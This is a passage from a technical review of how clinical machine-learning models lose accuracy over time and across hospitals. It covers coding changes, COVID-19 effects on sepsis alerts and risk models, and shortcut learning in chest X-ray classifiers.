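If new codes cause the damage, translating them should repair it, as it largely did for heart rate. The 2025 study by Fernández-Narro and colleagues shows why this is harder for diagnoses. They used 239,246 adult admissions from MIMIC-IV, with 6,970 deaths, and predicted death in hospital from demographics and codes for diagnoses and procedures. ICD-9 has about 13,000 codes and ICD-10 about 68,000, so they first grouped both into shared chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. They trained separate models on each year's data from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on all 12 years.

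On nearly every measure, models did best when the training and test years were on the same side of the switch to ICD-10. Models trained on ICD-10 records also did worse on patients from before the switch, so the models' age alone does not explain the drop in performance. Grouping the codes into chapters had not made the two systems equivalent. After the switch, the procedure chapters for the cardiovascular system and for "other procedures" became less common, while imaging became more common. The change of coding did not alter what a heart rate of 80 means, but ICD-10 divided up medical care differently, so chapters with the same name covered slightly different patients.

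The researchers also tested whether changes in the data coincided with changes in performance, and most of their p-values were 0.02 or 0.03. These values overstate the evidence because the test treats the 12 years as independent, although neighbouring years resemble each other. Any two things that each changed once in the middle of the decade would look related.

Admission dates in MIMIC-IV are uncertain because it assigns each patient to a three-year group instead of giving the true year. Fernández-Narro and colleagues estimated a year for each admission, with an error of up to one year either way. The break in their data appeared at 2014, although the hospital changed codes in October 2015, so someone who took the estimated dates literally would look for the cause a year too early. The researchers warn that their estimates may also have made the break look sharper than it was. They reached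 the same main conclusions when they repeated the analysis with the three-year groups, but this can't show how sudden the change was because the switch falls inside the 2014–2016 group.

*Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) uses the 2008–2016 groups for development and the 2017–2019 and 2020–2022 groups for testing, without estimating individual years. It includes one stay per patient. An admission near a boundary can still belong to the calendar year just outside its group.

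Where the exact date of the drop in performance is known, it is consistent with a change in coding as the cause. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* found that performance declined slightly over the years and then dropped markedly from October 2015. The paper's remedy, which trains a network to treat old and new codes alike, had a small effect. The full method reached an AUROC of 0.619 for predictions 360 days ahead, and removing either of its two main components lowered this to between 0.603 and 0.606.

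Free text can change too. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for tracking changes in health data, examined written reports from emergency dispatchers in Spain's Valencian Community. The reports changed abruptly at the end of 2014, when the service changed its protocols and its storage system. Models trained only on the earlier reports did worst across the whole period. Because the service made both changes at once, the reports alone can't show which one harmed the models' performance more.

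### When staff measure less often

Even a perfect translation of codes does not account for the habits of the people taking the measurements. A nurse who checks a patient's blood pressure every ten minutes is probably worried, so the timing of measurements can help predict death. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, tested whether this information remains useful in other datasets. He trained models on 7,762 Boston patients from the MetaVision years of MIMIC-III, then tested them on 21,682 later patients at the same hospital and on 43,878 patients in eICU, a database covering many hospitals, after matching the variables by hand.

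| Inputs from the first 48 hours | AUROC, later Boston patients | AUROC, 204 eICU hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Trends and variability added | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Timing and frequency of measurement added | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends in the patient's condition helped in both places. The timing of measurements helped in Boston but gave no clear benefit in the other hospitals.

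When Pike trained on eICU patients instead, timing improved predictions both in eICU hospitals that the model had not seen and in Boston. It still did so when he cut the eICU training set to 7,762 patients, so the number of patients can't explain the difference. Pike suggests that training on many hospitals exposes a model to more ways of working, though the two databases also differ in their patients and in how they define variables.

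He then deleted three-quarters of the measurements at random from the eICU test records. Models that used timing now did worse than models that ignored it. Retraining them on records with similar deletions restored their advantage, so the problem was mainly a mismatch between training and test records. But the retrained models did worse on complete records. A hospital that starts measuring less often may need a different model from one that doesn't, even if both use the same software and codes.

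### Recent records or a longer history

Hospitals usually respond to such changes by retraining on recent data. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, measured how often this would help. Using claims from an insurer that mostly covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, they defined 1,010 tasks, each predicting one outcome in one year between 2015 and 2020. For each task they trained one model on that year's data and another on the previous year's, then tested both on the same patients from the later year. The newer model was meaningfully better in only 9.7% of the tasks.

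In 93.0% of the tasks, though, they found some subgroup for whom the newer model was better. Their algorithm searched for such subgroups and could use the outcome to define them, so this figure is less alarming than it looks. For example, if doctors start screening for cancer at 45 instead of 50, last year's model will fail for people aged 45 to 50 who turn out to have cancer. A doctor can't identify those people in advance, but the model's failure in this subgroup shows what has changed.

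Training on a longer history often works better than training on recent data alone. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, present EMDOT, a framework that trains a model at each date on the data available then and tests it on every later period. They compared training on the last four periods with training on all the data available. Because the full history also contains more patients, they also trained on a random sample of it no larger than the recent set.

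For older models, training on the full history was more reliable than training on recent data in every data set except national COVID-19 records, where recent data always did better. For intensive-care records, liver-transplant candidates and chest X-rays, the advantage of the full history came from its larger number of patients. It disappeared when Zhou and colleagues cut the full history to the size of the recent set.

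In a national register of lung-cancer cases, the variety of the older records mattered more. The register introduced a set of fields on the extent of the disease in 1983, replaced it with another by 1988 and dropped the second set in 2003. Each new set improved newly trained models. Models trained only on recent years depended on the second set and got much worse when the register dropped it. Models trained on the full history after 1988 avoided that decline, probably because they had also learned from cases that lacked those fields.

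Training on many years of records did not stop the Boston models from performing worse in 2008, because MetaVision's codes had never appeared in those records. Older records help a model handle a change only if they contain something similar, as they did for the cancer register, which had returned to something like an earlier format.

Zhou and colleagues also found that a random split can favour the wrong model. For breast, colon and lung cancer, a neural network beat logistic regression by 0.003 to 0.006 under a random split, but logistic regression overtook it once the models were 30, 5 and 4 years old respectively. Performance stayed fairly stable for predicting death in intensive care with MIMIC-IV, although the performance of Yang's sepsis network nearly collapsed on patients from the same hospital over much the same years. Therefore, whether a hospital's records have "shifted" depends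 on what the model predicts and which parts of the record it uses. The three-year date groups may have smoothed out some changes.

Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, tried to get more from old records than simple pooling does. Their method, ADAPT, fits a separate model to each year and keeps the weighted mixtures of these models that still predict well on current patients. Any of those mixtures might describe future patients, so ADAPT chooses the model that performs best in the worst of these cases.

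They tested it on suicide attempts among mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, using records from 2005 to 2021. They measured ageing as the share of a new model's advantage over chance that an older model loses:

loss = (AUROC_new − AUROC_old) / (AUROC_new − 0.5).

After eight years, models trained on a single year had lost more than 17%, models trained on all the data up to that year 12.1%, and ADAPT 7.65%. If a new model scored 0.80, with these losses the old ones would score about 0.75, 0.76 and 0.78. When Xiong and colleagues tested the Boston models on patients at Duke University's hospitals, ADAPT again lost the least over two years.

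These models used diagnoses that the researchers had translated from ICD-9 and ICD-10 into common groups. Without that step, mixing old models would not help with new codes, because none of them would give an unfamiliar code any weight. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for unprecedented events, such as a new pandemic.

### Pretraining on whole patient histories

A foundation model for health records learns general patterns from a large number of patients before anyone trains it for a particular task. These patterns may change less over the years than individual codes do, which could keep predictions accurate for longer. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained a network on Stanford patients to predict the next day's medical codes from a patient's earlier ones. They then froze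 the network and fitted a logistic regression to its summary of each patient, using admissions from 2009–2012. For comparison, they fitted another logistic regression directly to indicators of which codes appeared in the record and when.

Where performance declined over time, the pretrained version usually declined less. For predicting stays of a week or more, its AUROC fell by an average of 1.3% in later years, against 4.5% for the simpler model. For predicting transfer to intensive care in 2017–2021, the falls were 3.3% and 8.0%. For predicting readmission within 30 days, however, the pretrained version declined more, by 7.3% against 4.4%. Pretraining had mixed effects on calibration, so a hospital that acts on the predicted risks themselves might gain nothing from it.

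Networks of the same design trained directly on each task generally did no better than the pretrained ones, which suggests that pretraining itself contributed. Part of the benefit may also come from giving the network each diagnosis code together with its broader categories. For example, a code for earwax in both ears also counted as earwax and as a disorder of the external ear. When a detailed code is rare or new, the model can still use the broader category.

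Pretraining on more patients improved the results further, up to 1.8 million patients. But the smallest pretraining set covered 2009–2012 and the largest ran to 2019, while the later test patients came from 2020–2021. Because the largest set was also the most recent, the experiment can't separate the benefit of more patients from that of newer records.

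## Hospital records before and during the COVID-19 pandemic

The Boston hospital changed its record-keeping software in 2008 and its diagnosis codes in 2015, so researchers could study each change separately. Within a few weeks in the spring of 2020, the COVID-19 pandemic changed who came to hospital, what staff measured, which patients counted as having the outcome, and how common the outcome was.

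Britain's National Health Service reported a 57% drop in emergency attendances in April 2020. Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021), in *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, found that the drop at Southampton General Hospital was mainly among walk-in patients, many of them with wounds or injured limbs. The patients who still came were older and more likely to need a hospital bed and to have their vital signs recorded.

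*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) studies a university hospital in Munich, where record-keeping also changed. The share of surgical patients with no white-cell count on file before their operation fell from 23% before the pandemic to 12% in the first wave. Anaesthetists recorded a standard severity grade for 71% of patients before the pandemic, 81% in the first wave and 85% by late 2021. The pre-pandemic figures are averages over almost six years, so some of this improvement may have come before 2020.

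The meaning of an outcome could change too. A COVID-19 patient with failing lungs who had blood cultures and antibiotics could meet the usual database definition of sepsis without having the bacterial infection that hospitals design their sepsis routines for. The frequency of outcomes also changed very quickly. In *PandemicPrediction*, Fridgeirsson and Reps found that among insured Americans with COVID-19, 28% of those diagnosed in the first quarter of 2020 were hospitalized, compared with 1.8% of those diagnosed in the second quarter of 2022.

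### More sepsis alerts from fewer patients

The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the medical-record software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. Every 15 to 20 minutes, it gives each patient a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many.

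Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the nurses were right. They collected the model's scores from Michigan and three other health systems between November 2019 and April 2020, counting at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The increase was fairly consistent at the larger hospitals and varied more among the smaller ones.

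Cancelled operations explain part of this, because they kept away many of the healthier patients. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, false alarms or both.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and the number of alerts can't reveal it. If a share π of patients has sepsis, the share with an alert is

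sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π).

Very different combinations give the same total. The figures below are for a hypothetical model:

| | Before | More sepsis, same model | Same amount of sepsis, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.6% | 28% | 5.6% |
| Sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Specificity | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | 21% |
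| Alerts that are correct | 37% | 80% | 16% |

Nurses would get the same number of alerts in the last two columns, but the alerts have become much more reliable in one and much less reliable in the other. Even correct alerts could have been a nuisance in 2020, because staff were short of time and a routine for bacterial sepsis may not suit a patient with COVID-19.

Data from Germany include both alerts and accuracy. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models from a different company, Dedalus HealthCare, at two hospitals. At the community hospital in Nürtingen, the sepsis model learned from patients treated in 2009–2017 and then gave these results:

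| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Patients with an alert | 11.9% | 13.1% | 14.7% | 17.2% |
| AUROC | 0.963 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.956 |

The share of patients with an alert rose by 45%, similar to the increase in the number of alerts in the American hospitals. Yet AUROC hardly changed, and the rise had started before the pandemic. Sepsis was no more common in 2021 than in 2018, so nearly all the additional alerts were false. Alerts probably increased because patients' records had grown longer and contained more observations. If this raises everyone's score slightly, more patients cross a fixed threshold, but AUROC stays the same because the patients' ranking doesn't change.

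### What the Epic model had learned

The best-known evidence against the Epic model predates the pandemic. In 2021 Michigan researchers published an external validation, a test on patients who weren't in the data Epic had used. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it covered adults admitted between 6 December 2018 and 20 October 2019, of whom 7% developed sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. COVID-19 can't explain these results, and they don't show whether the model got worse in 2020.

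The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how each side defined sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the clinically meaningful one.

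A later study at the same hospital shows how much the model's measured accuracy depends on when its scores were recorded. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes an analysis of the model's scores for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, with only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

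The researchers suspect that the model was picking up the doctors' suspicions. Doctors order cultures and antibiotics when they already think a patient may have sepsis, so a model can score well on complete records by responding to those orders, but this doesn't help a doctor who has not yet noticed anything. The orders may not explain the whole difference, because the model also has fewer measurements early in a stay.

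If the suspicion is right, it offers another possible explanation for the alerts of 2020. Doctors faced with a new disease probably ordered more tests and antibiotics for feverish patients, and the model might have raised alerts in response. Checking this would require knowing how the model weighs such orders and what the training records contained. Besides the list of inputs, outsiders knew that Epic had used 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems to fit a penalised logistic regression (one that keeps its coefficients small to avoid overfitting). That description doesn't show, for example, how Epic labelled patients with severe influenza, who would be the training patients most similar to those with COVID-19. It also doesn't allow anyone to separate the effect of the billing codes from differences between Michigan's patients and those in Epic's training data.

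Other external validations of the model produced AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own records to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3.

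Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the new version still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90, so early prediction seems possible. However, they had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. In August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version.

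The old version's results differed by 0.19 between health systems, in roughly the same years and with the same definition of sepsis. That difference is far larger than any decline the pandemic caused in the next group of models.

### Models trained before the pandemic

Duckworth and colleagues trained their Southampton model on 40,309 emergency attendances from April 2019 onwards. The model predicted whether a patient would be admitted from what staff knew at triage, such as age, vital signs and the main complaint. Andonov and colleagues predicted death in hospital after surgery from information available before the operation. Both teams used gradient-boosted trees, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

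| Test | Records | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southampton, before lockdown | 37,367 attendances | 0.856 | 0.852–0.859 |
| Southampton, 23 March to 30 April 2020 | 4,726 attendances | 0.826 | 0.814–0.837 |
| Munich, June 2014 to March 2020 | held-out part of 107,468 patients | 0.951 | 0.941–0.962 |
| Munich, April to May 2020 | 2,251 patients | 0.914 | 0.871–0.957 |
| Munich, June to September 2020 | 6,504 patients | 0.931 | 0.909–0.953 |
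| Munich, October 2020 to May 2021 | 12,112 patients | 0.944 | 0.929–0.959 |

The fall at Southampton is small but larger than chance would explain. Duckworth and colleagues could not tell whether the relation between symptoms and admission had changed or whether the patients who still came were harder to classify. The second explanation is plausible because any model can rank a cut finger below a suspected heart attack, so when people with cut fingers stay at home, AUROC falls even if no individual prediction has got worse. Comparing patients with the same complaint before and after the lockdown would help separate the two explanations.

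Average precision, the measure used in the stop-sign example, instead rose at Southampton during the pandemic because a larger share of patients needed admission. But when the researchers set the threshold to catch 75% of admissions in both periods, they found more false alarms during the pandemic among the patients who went home.

Munich's AUROC for the first wave is uncertain because only 22 of the 2,251 patients died. The false-alarm rate is better measured because it is based on the 2,229 survivors. Specificity fell from 0.927 to 0.894, and the intervals don't overlap. At the lower specificity, the model flagged about 70 more survivors as likely to die. AUROC then recovered as the hospital returned to its usual mix of operations, which would not have happened if the model had merely become out of date.

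Andonov and colleagues also retrained their models with first-wave patients included and tested them on patients from June to September 2020. The retrained trees scored 0.907, against 0.931 for the old ones, and a neural network dropped from 0.907 to 0.747 after retraining. Andonov and colleagues advise hospitals not to retrain too early, since a change may be temporary. The advice is sensible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. First-wave patients made up just 2% of the new training set, and the retrained trees also scored lower on their own held-out patients (0.923 against 0.951). A new random split and new settings could have made as much difference as the pandemic patients did.

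The German study covered sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury in about 370,000 cases from Nürtingen and a heart and diabetes centre in Bad Oeynhausen. None of its six models had an AUROC in 2020 or 2021 more than 0.011 below its 2019 value, and no difference between years was statistically significant. The researchers, several of them Dedalus employees, had removed inputs that typically appear only after doctors suspect the condition. But they scored each patient at the end of the stay, because discharge codes don't show when sepsis or delirium began. A stable AUROC at discharge doesn't establish that warnings on the first day were equally stable. The Epic model, after all, had reached 0.87 when researchers counted the whole stay.

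In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 133,814 emergency presentations from 2016 and 2017 at a hospital in Perth, Western Australia, and tested it every quarter from 2018 to 2023. In these tests, its mean AUROC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 it had achieved on 2016–2017 data, and its lowest was 0.844.

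The hospital would use such a model to forecast how many beds it needs by adding up the admission probabilities of everyone in the emergency department. It admitted roughly 60 emergency patients a day, and these forecasts were wrong by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every six months reduced the error to 4.0 beds. With about 208 patients a day, adding five percentage points to every patient's predicted risk would make the forecast ten beds too high without changing AUROC.

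All the measures worsened most in the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major COVID-19 wave, almost two years after Munich and Southampton. The timing suggests that the disease, or the hospital's response to it, caused some of the decline, although the model was also four years old by then.

### Larger falls with other possible causes

Much bigger drops appear in studies that changed more than the date. Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, tried to detect COVID-19 from routine blood tests at a hospital in Linz, Austria. They had 1,037 positive cases. Most of the negative ones were blood tests from 2019, before the virus had reached the country. Gradient-boosted trees gave three very different results:

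| Training and test patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random split of all patients from 2019 and 2020 | 0.963 |
| The same kind of split, but tested only on 2020 patients who had a COVID-19 test | 0.917 |
| Trained on data up to October 2020, tested on November and December | 0.814 |

The first result makes performance look better than it is because almost 90% of the cases came from 2019. A model could do well partly by recognising a record's year, and many of the 2019 patients had no symptoms resembling COVID-19. In the second test, every patient had been a candidate for COVID-19 testing, so they were harder to tell apart.

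It is tempting to put the further fall to 0.814 down to the passage of time, as Roland and colleagues do. However, most of the positive cases came at the end of the year. The model in the second row learned from about 620 of them and the one in the third row from only about 230. Training the second model on equally few would have shown how much the smaller number mattered. The fall itself is not a fluke: with 785 positive cases in the final test, sampling error is about 0.02 either way. (The researchers report only the variation between random seeds, which for this method was zero.)

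*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (Luchian, Salim and colleagues, 2025) reports a still larger drop, in a model meant to predict which infections with *Acinetobacter* bacteria would resist every antibiotic tested. The model scored 0.924 in cross-validation (repeated training and testing on different parts of the data) on episodes from 2020–2023, but 0.586 on episodes from 2024. The drop has less to do with the pandemic than it seems, because the training data included the pandemic years and the 2024 episodes came afterwards. Meanwhile, the share of fully resistant infections had fallen from 75% to 38%.

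The 2024 test set had only 60 episodes, so the 95% interval is wide, roughly 0.44 to 0.74, but still well below 0.924. (The paper also gives the number of episodes in 2024 as 93, without explaining the difference.) A more serious problem is that the model's inputs included the laboratory results for 25 antibiotics, and Luchian and colleagues note that these results alone reproduce the outcome. A simple rule that checked whether any drug still worked would have been right every year. The drop therefore points to a problem with how the model learned or how the researchers prepared the data, and it is poor evidence that the infections had become harder to predict.

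Forecasts of emergency visits in Mallorca also got worse. Crisafulli, del Río Mangada and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands*, trained random forests on visits from December 2015 to February 2018, using the calendar, population figures and weather forecasts. In the year before the pandemic, the version without weather data had a typical error of 9% for morning shifts, 10% for afternoons and 12% for nights. They left out March 2020 to December 2021 and tested the old models on 2022. Errors had grown considerably for every shift except nights.

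Some of that growth would probably have happened without the pandemic. Visits had been rising for years, and a random forest predicts averages of past values, so it can't predict values above the highest in its training data. The 2022 test came nearly four years after the last training record, while the pre-pandemic test began only a year after it.

### Ranking patients and predicting numbers

The models trained before the pandemic and tested on the same task during it lost at most about 0.04 in AUROC. Nearly all of them rank patients by how ill or frail they are, and age and existing illness remained good guides to that in 2020, even though the patients had changed. The Linz data fit this explanation. For predicting which COVID-19 patients would die, the best model's AUROC fell from 0.881 under a random split to 0.857 on later patients, a much smaller fall than for detecting the infection.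 This comparison is rough because the whole data set includes only 118 deaths.

Fridgeirsson and Reps ran a harder test of the idea. Early in 2020, other researchers had built risk scores for COVID-19 by training on influenza patients, because they had too few COVID-19 patients. Fridgeirsson and Reps applied these scores to 4.2 million Americans with COVID-19, in three-month groups from 2020 to 2023. The scores worked well from the start and performed best in the winter of 2020–2021. By early 2023, after vaccines, new treatments and the Omicron variant had changed who became seriously ill, AUROC was about 0.07 below its peak.

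*From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a score, developed in China, that predicts which rehabilitation patients will catch an infection in hospital. The score had an AUROC of 0.741 on the 361 patients used to build it, and a simplified version reached 0.799 on 332 patients elsewhere. The paper reports stable performance before and during the pandemic. This can't be counted with the other stable results, because the 361 patients were admitted between 2018 and 2025, so the score was built on data from both periods.

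Performance fell most on tasks that depend on how many people come to hospital, whom doctors decide to test, or how high the overall risk is. Examples are visits in Mallorca, beds in Perth, alerts in the American hospitals and the detection of COVID-19 in Linz. People changed their behaviour within days of a lockdown, and hospitals changed their testing rules almost as fast, but an 80-year-old with heart failure was still at higher risk than a healthy 30-year-old.

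Even the influenza scores were worse at estimating risk than at ranking patients by it. In the first quarter of 2020, their predicted risks of hospital admission were wrong by an average of 26 percentage points. Over the whole period the median error was 2.5 points, but only about 7.5% of patients were admitted in a typical quarter, so a planner who added up the predicted risks to estimate the number of beds needed could easily have been wrong by a third.

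## Medical scans and signals that reveal where they were recorded

An X-ray or a heart recording contains traces of the equipment that produced it, such as the sharpness of an image or the position of a label. If most of the sick patients in a training set come from one hospital, a model can score well by recognising that hospital's equipment. The equipment is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the outcome in the training data but not in data collected under different conditions. A test set drawn at random from the same hospitals can't expose the shortcut.

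### Pneumonia at two hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 42,396 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Many Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The labels also differed, because a Mount Sinai image was labeled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

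The table shows AUROC on held-out images.

| Training images | Mount Sinai and NIH pooled | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images, but within each hospital it did no better than a network trained there alone. The pooled score is higher because it also compares patients across hospitals. In nearly three-quarters of the pairs used to compute it, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs show, gives an AUROC of 0.861.

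The fall from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana mainly shows that 0.931 was too high to begin with, not how much harm the shortcut did there. This network still had the highest score of the three in Indiana, though the ranking may be chance because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then isolated the effect by drawing sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the network scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 on those from Indiana. The rise on pooled images is far too large to be due to chance. The drop in Indiana is less certain, because the 95% interval around 0.641 runs from 0.552 to 0.730.

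Another network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would have done little to hide the source, since on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the NIH.

The same problem existed inside Mount Sinai. A network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 X-rays came from the wards or the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers learned how the network could tell them apart only after looking through the images by hand. The wards used Konica Minolta machines, while the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with the colours inverted.

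### COVID-19 images from separate collections

In 2020 many developers took their COVID-19 images from one collection and their healthy or other images from another, so the source predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a training set from 408 COVID-19 images, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

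Networks trained on the Valencia images also did much worse on images from elsewhere, even though one research team had published all of the Valencia images. The images without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, while the positive ones came from several hospitals at different times. The gap in performance remained with simpler networks, and also when a Valencia image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

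DeGrave and colleagues also changed the suspected shortcut directly by swapping the left-right markers between one COVID-positive and one COVID-negative image. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. This was a single pair of images, but the lungs stayed the same, so the markers must have changed the predictions.

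A test at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. The networks could recognise a patient's sex in X-rays from unfamiliar hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a network that recognises men keeps part of its score without detecting the disease.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for shortcuts in the data instead, using classifiers that each respond to one kind of shortcut. These classifiers could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and by contrast in COVIDx, a public collection released by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Such a result shows that a model could use a shortcut, but not that any particular model does.

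Merging collections can also put training data in the test set. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed 61 papers on COVID-19 models for chest scans and found no model fit for clinical use. The published version covered 62 papers and reached the same conclusion, according to the University of Cambridge (2021). Only 13 of the 61 papers reported a test on data from another source. In one of those, the "external" collection contained both of the collections used for training.

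The mistake is easy to make because, as Driggs, Selby and colleagues explain in *Machine Learning for COVID-19 Diagnosis and Prognostication*, people combine public collections and reissue them under new names. A list of collection names would not reveal the overlap, so the record has to trace each image back to where it first appeared.

### Provenance shift

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, give a formal definition of what goes wrong when such a model meets new data. Let Z be the source of a record, which influences both the input X and the outcome Y. Provenance shift occurs when

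P_train(Y | Z) ≠ P_test(Y | Z),

while Z still influences X and Y in the same way as before. In their example, a model looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site supplied training notes from patients chosen because they were likely to have the problem, and later sends notes from ordinary patients. A model that recognises the site's style of writing will now overestimate how many of its patients abuse drugs.

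The overall rate of the outcome need not change, and neither need each source's share of the records, so a hospital that monitors only those totals could miss the shift. Suppose s is a part of the input that says nothing about the outcome except through the source, such as a local abbreviation. Then

P(y | s) = Σ_z P(y | z) P(z | s).

The abbreviation still identifies the site just as reliably, so P(z | s) holds. But P(y | z) has changed, and the model still uses the old value to make its prediction.

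DeconDTN, their toolkit for text classifiers, resamples records to produce shifts of a chosen size, which it measures by

log α = log₁₀ [P(Y=1 | Z=1) / P(Y=1 | Z=0)].

Tan and colleagues trained classifiers at log α = −0.6, where 20% of the records from one source and 80% from the other were positive. They then tested at +0.6, where the two rates were swapped. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on the group for which it was least accurate.

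| Task | Standard training | Balanced by discarding records |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Death, from hospital notes | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Hate speech online | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Balancing discards training records until the outcome is equally common in every source. It had the highest average of the 18 methods compared, most of which barely improved on standard training. It is only a partial remedy, since 0.47 is still worse than chance.

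For a fixed classifier, accuracy changed almost linearly with log α. This is partly arithmetic, because accuracy on a source's records is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of positive and negative records. The size of the fall doesn't show how much of it comes from the classifier recognising the source, because positive records might be harder to classify than negative ones. To find that out, testers need a baseline to compare the classifier with.

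### Reversing the association on the same recordings

*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for foundation models of brain and heart recordings. Such a model contains an encoder, which turns each recording into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers leave the encoder unchanged and train a small classifier, the "head", to make a diagnosis from the embedding. The PhysioTRACE procedure tests whether the head relies on how or where the recording was made.

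The testers train two heads on the same embeddings. They train the exposed head on data in which source and diagnosis are correlated. For the control head, they weight the training records so that source and diagnosis are unrelated. They then freeze both heads.

They then weight the test records to reverse the association. A recording with diagnosis y and source u receives a weight proportional to

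π(y, u) / p(y, u),

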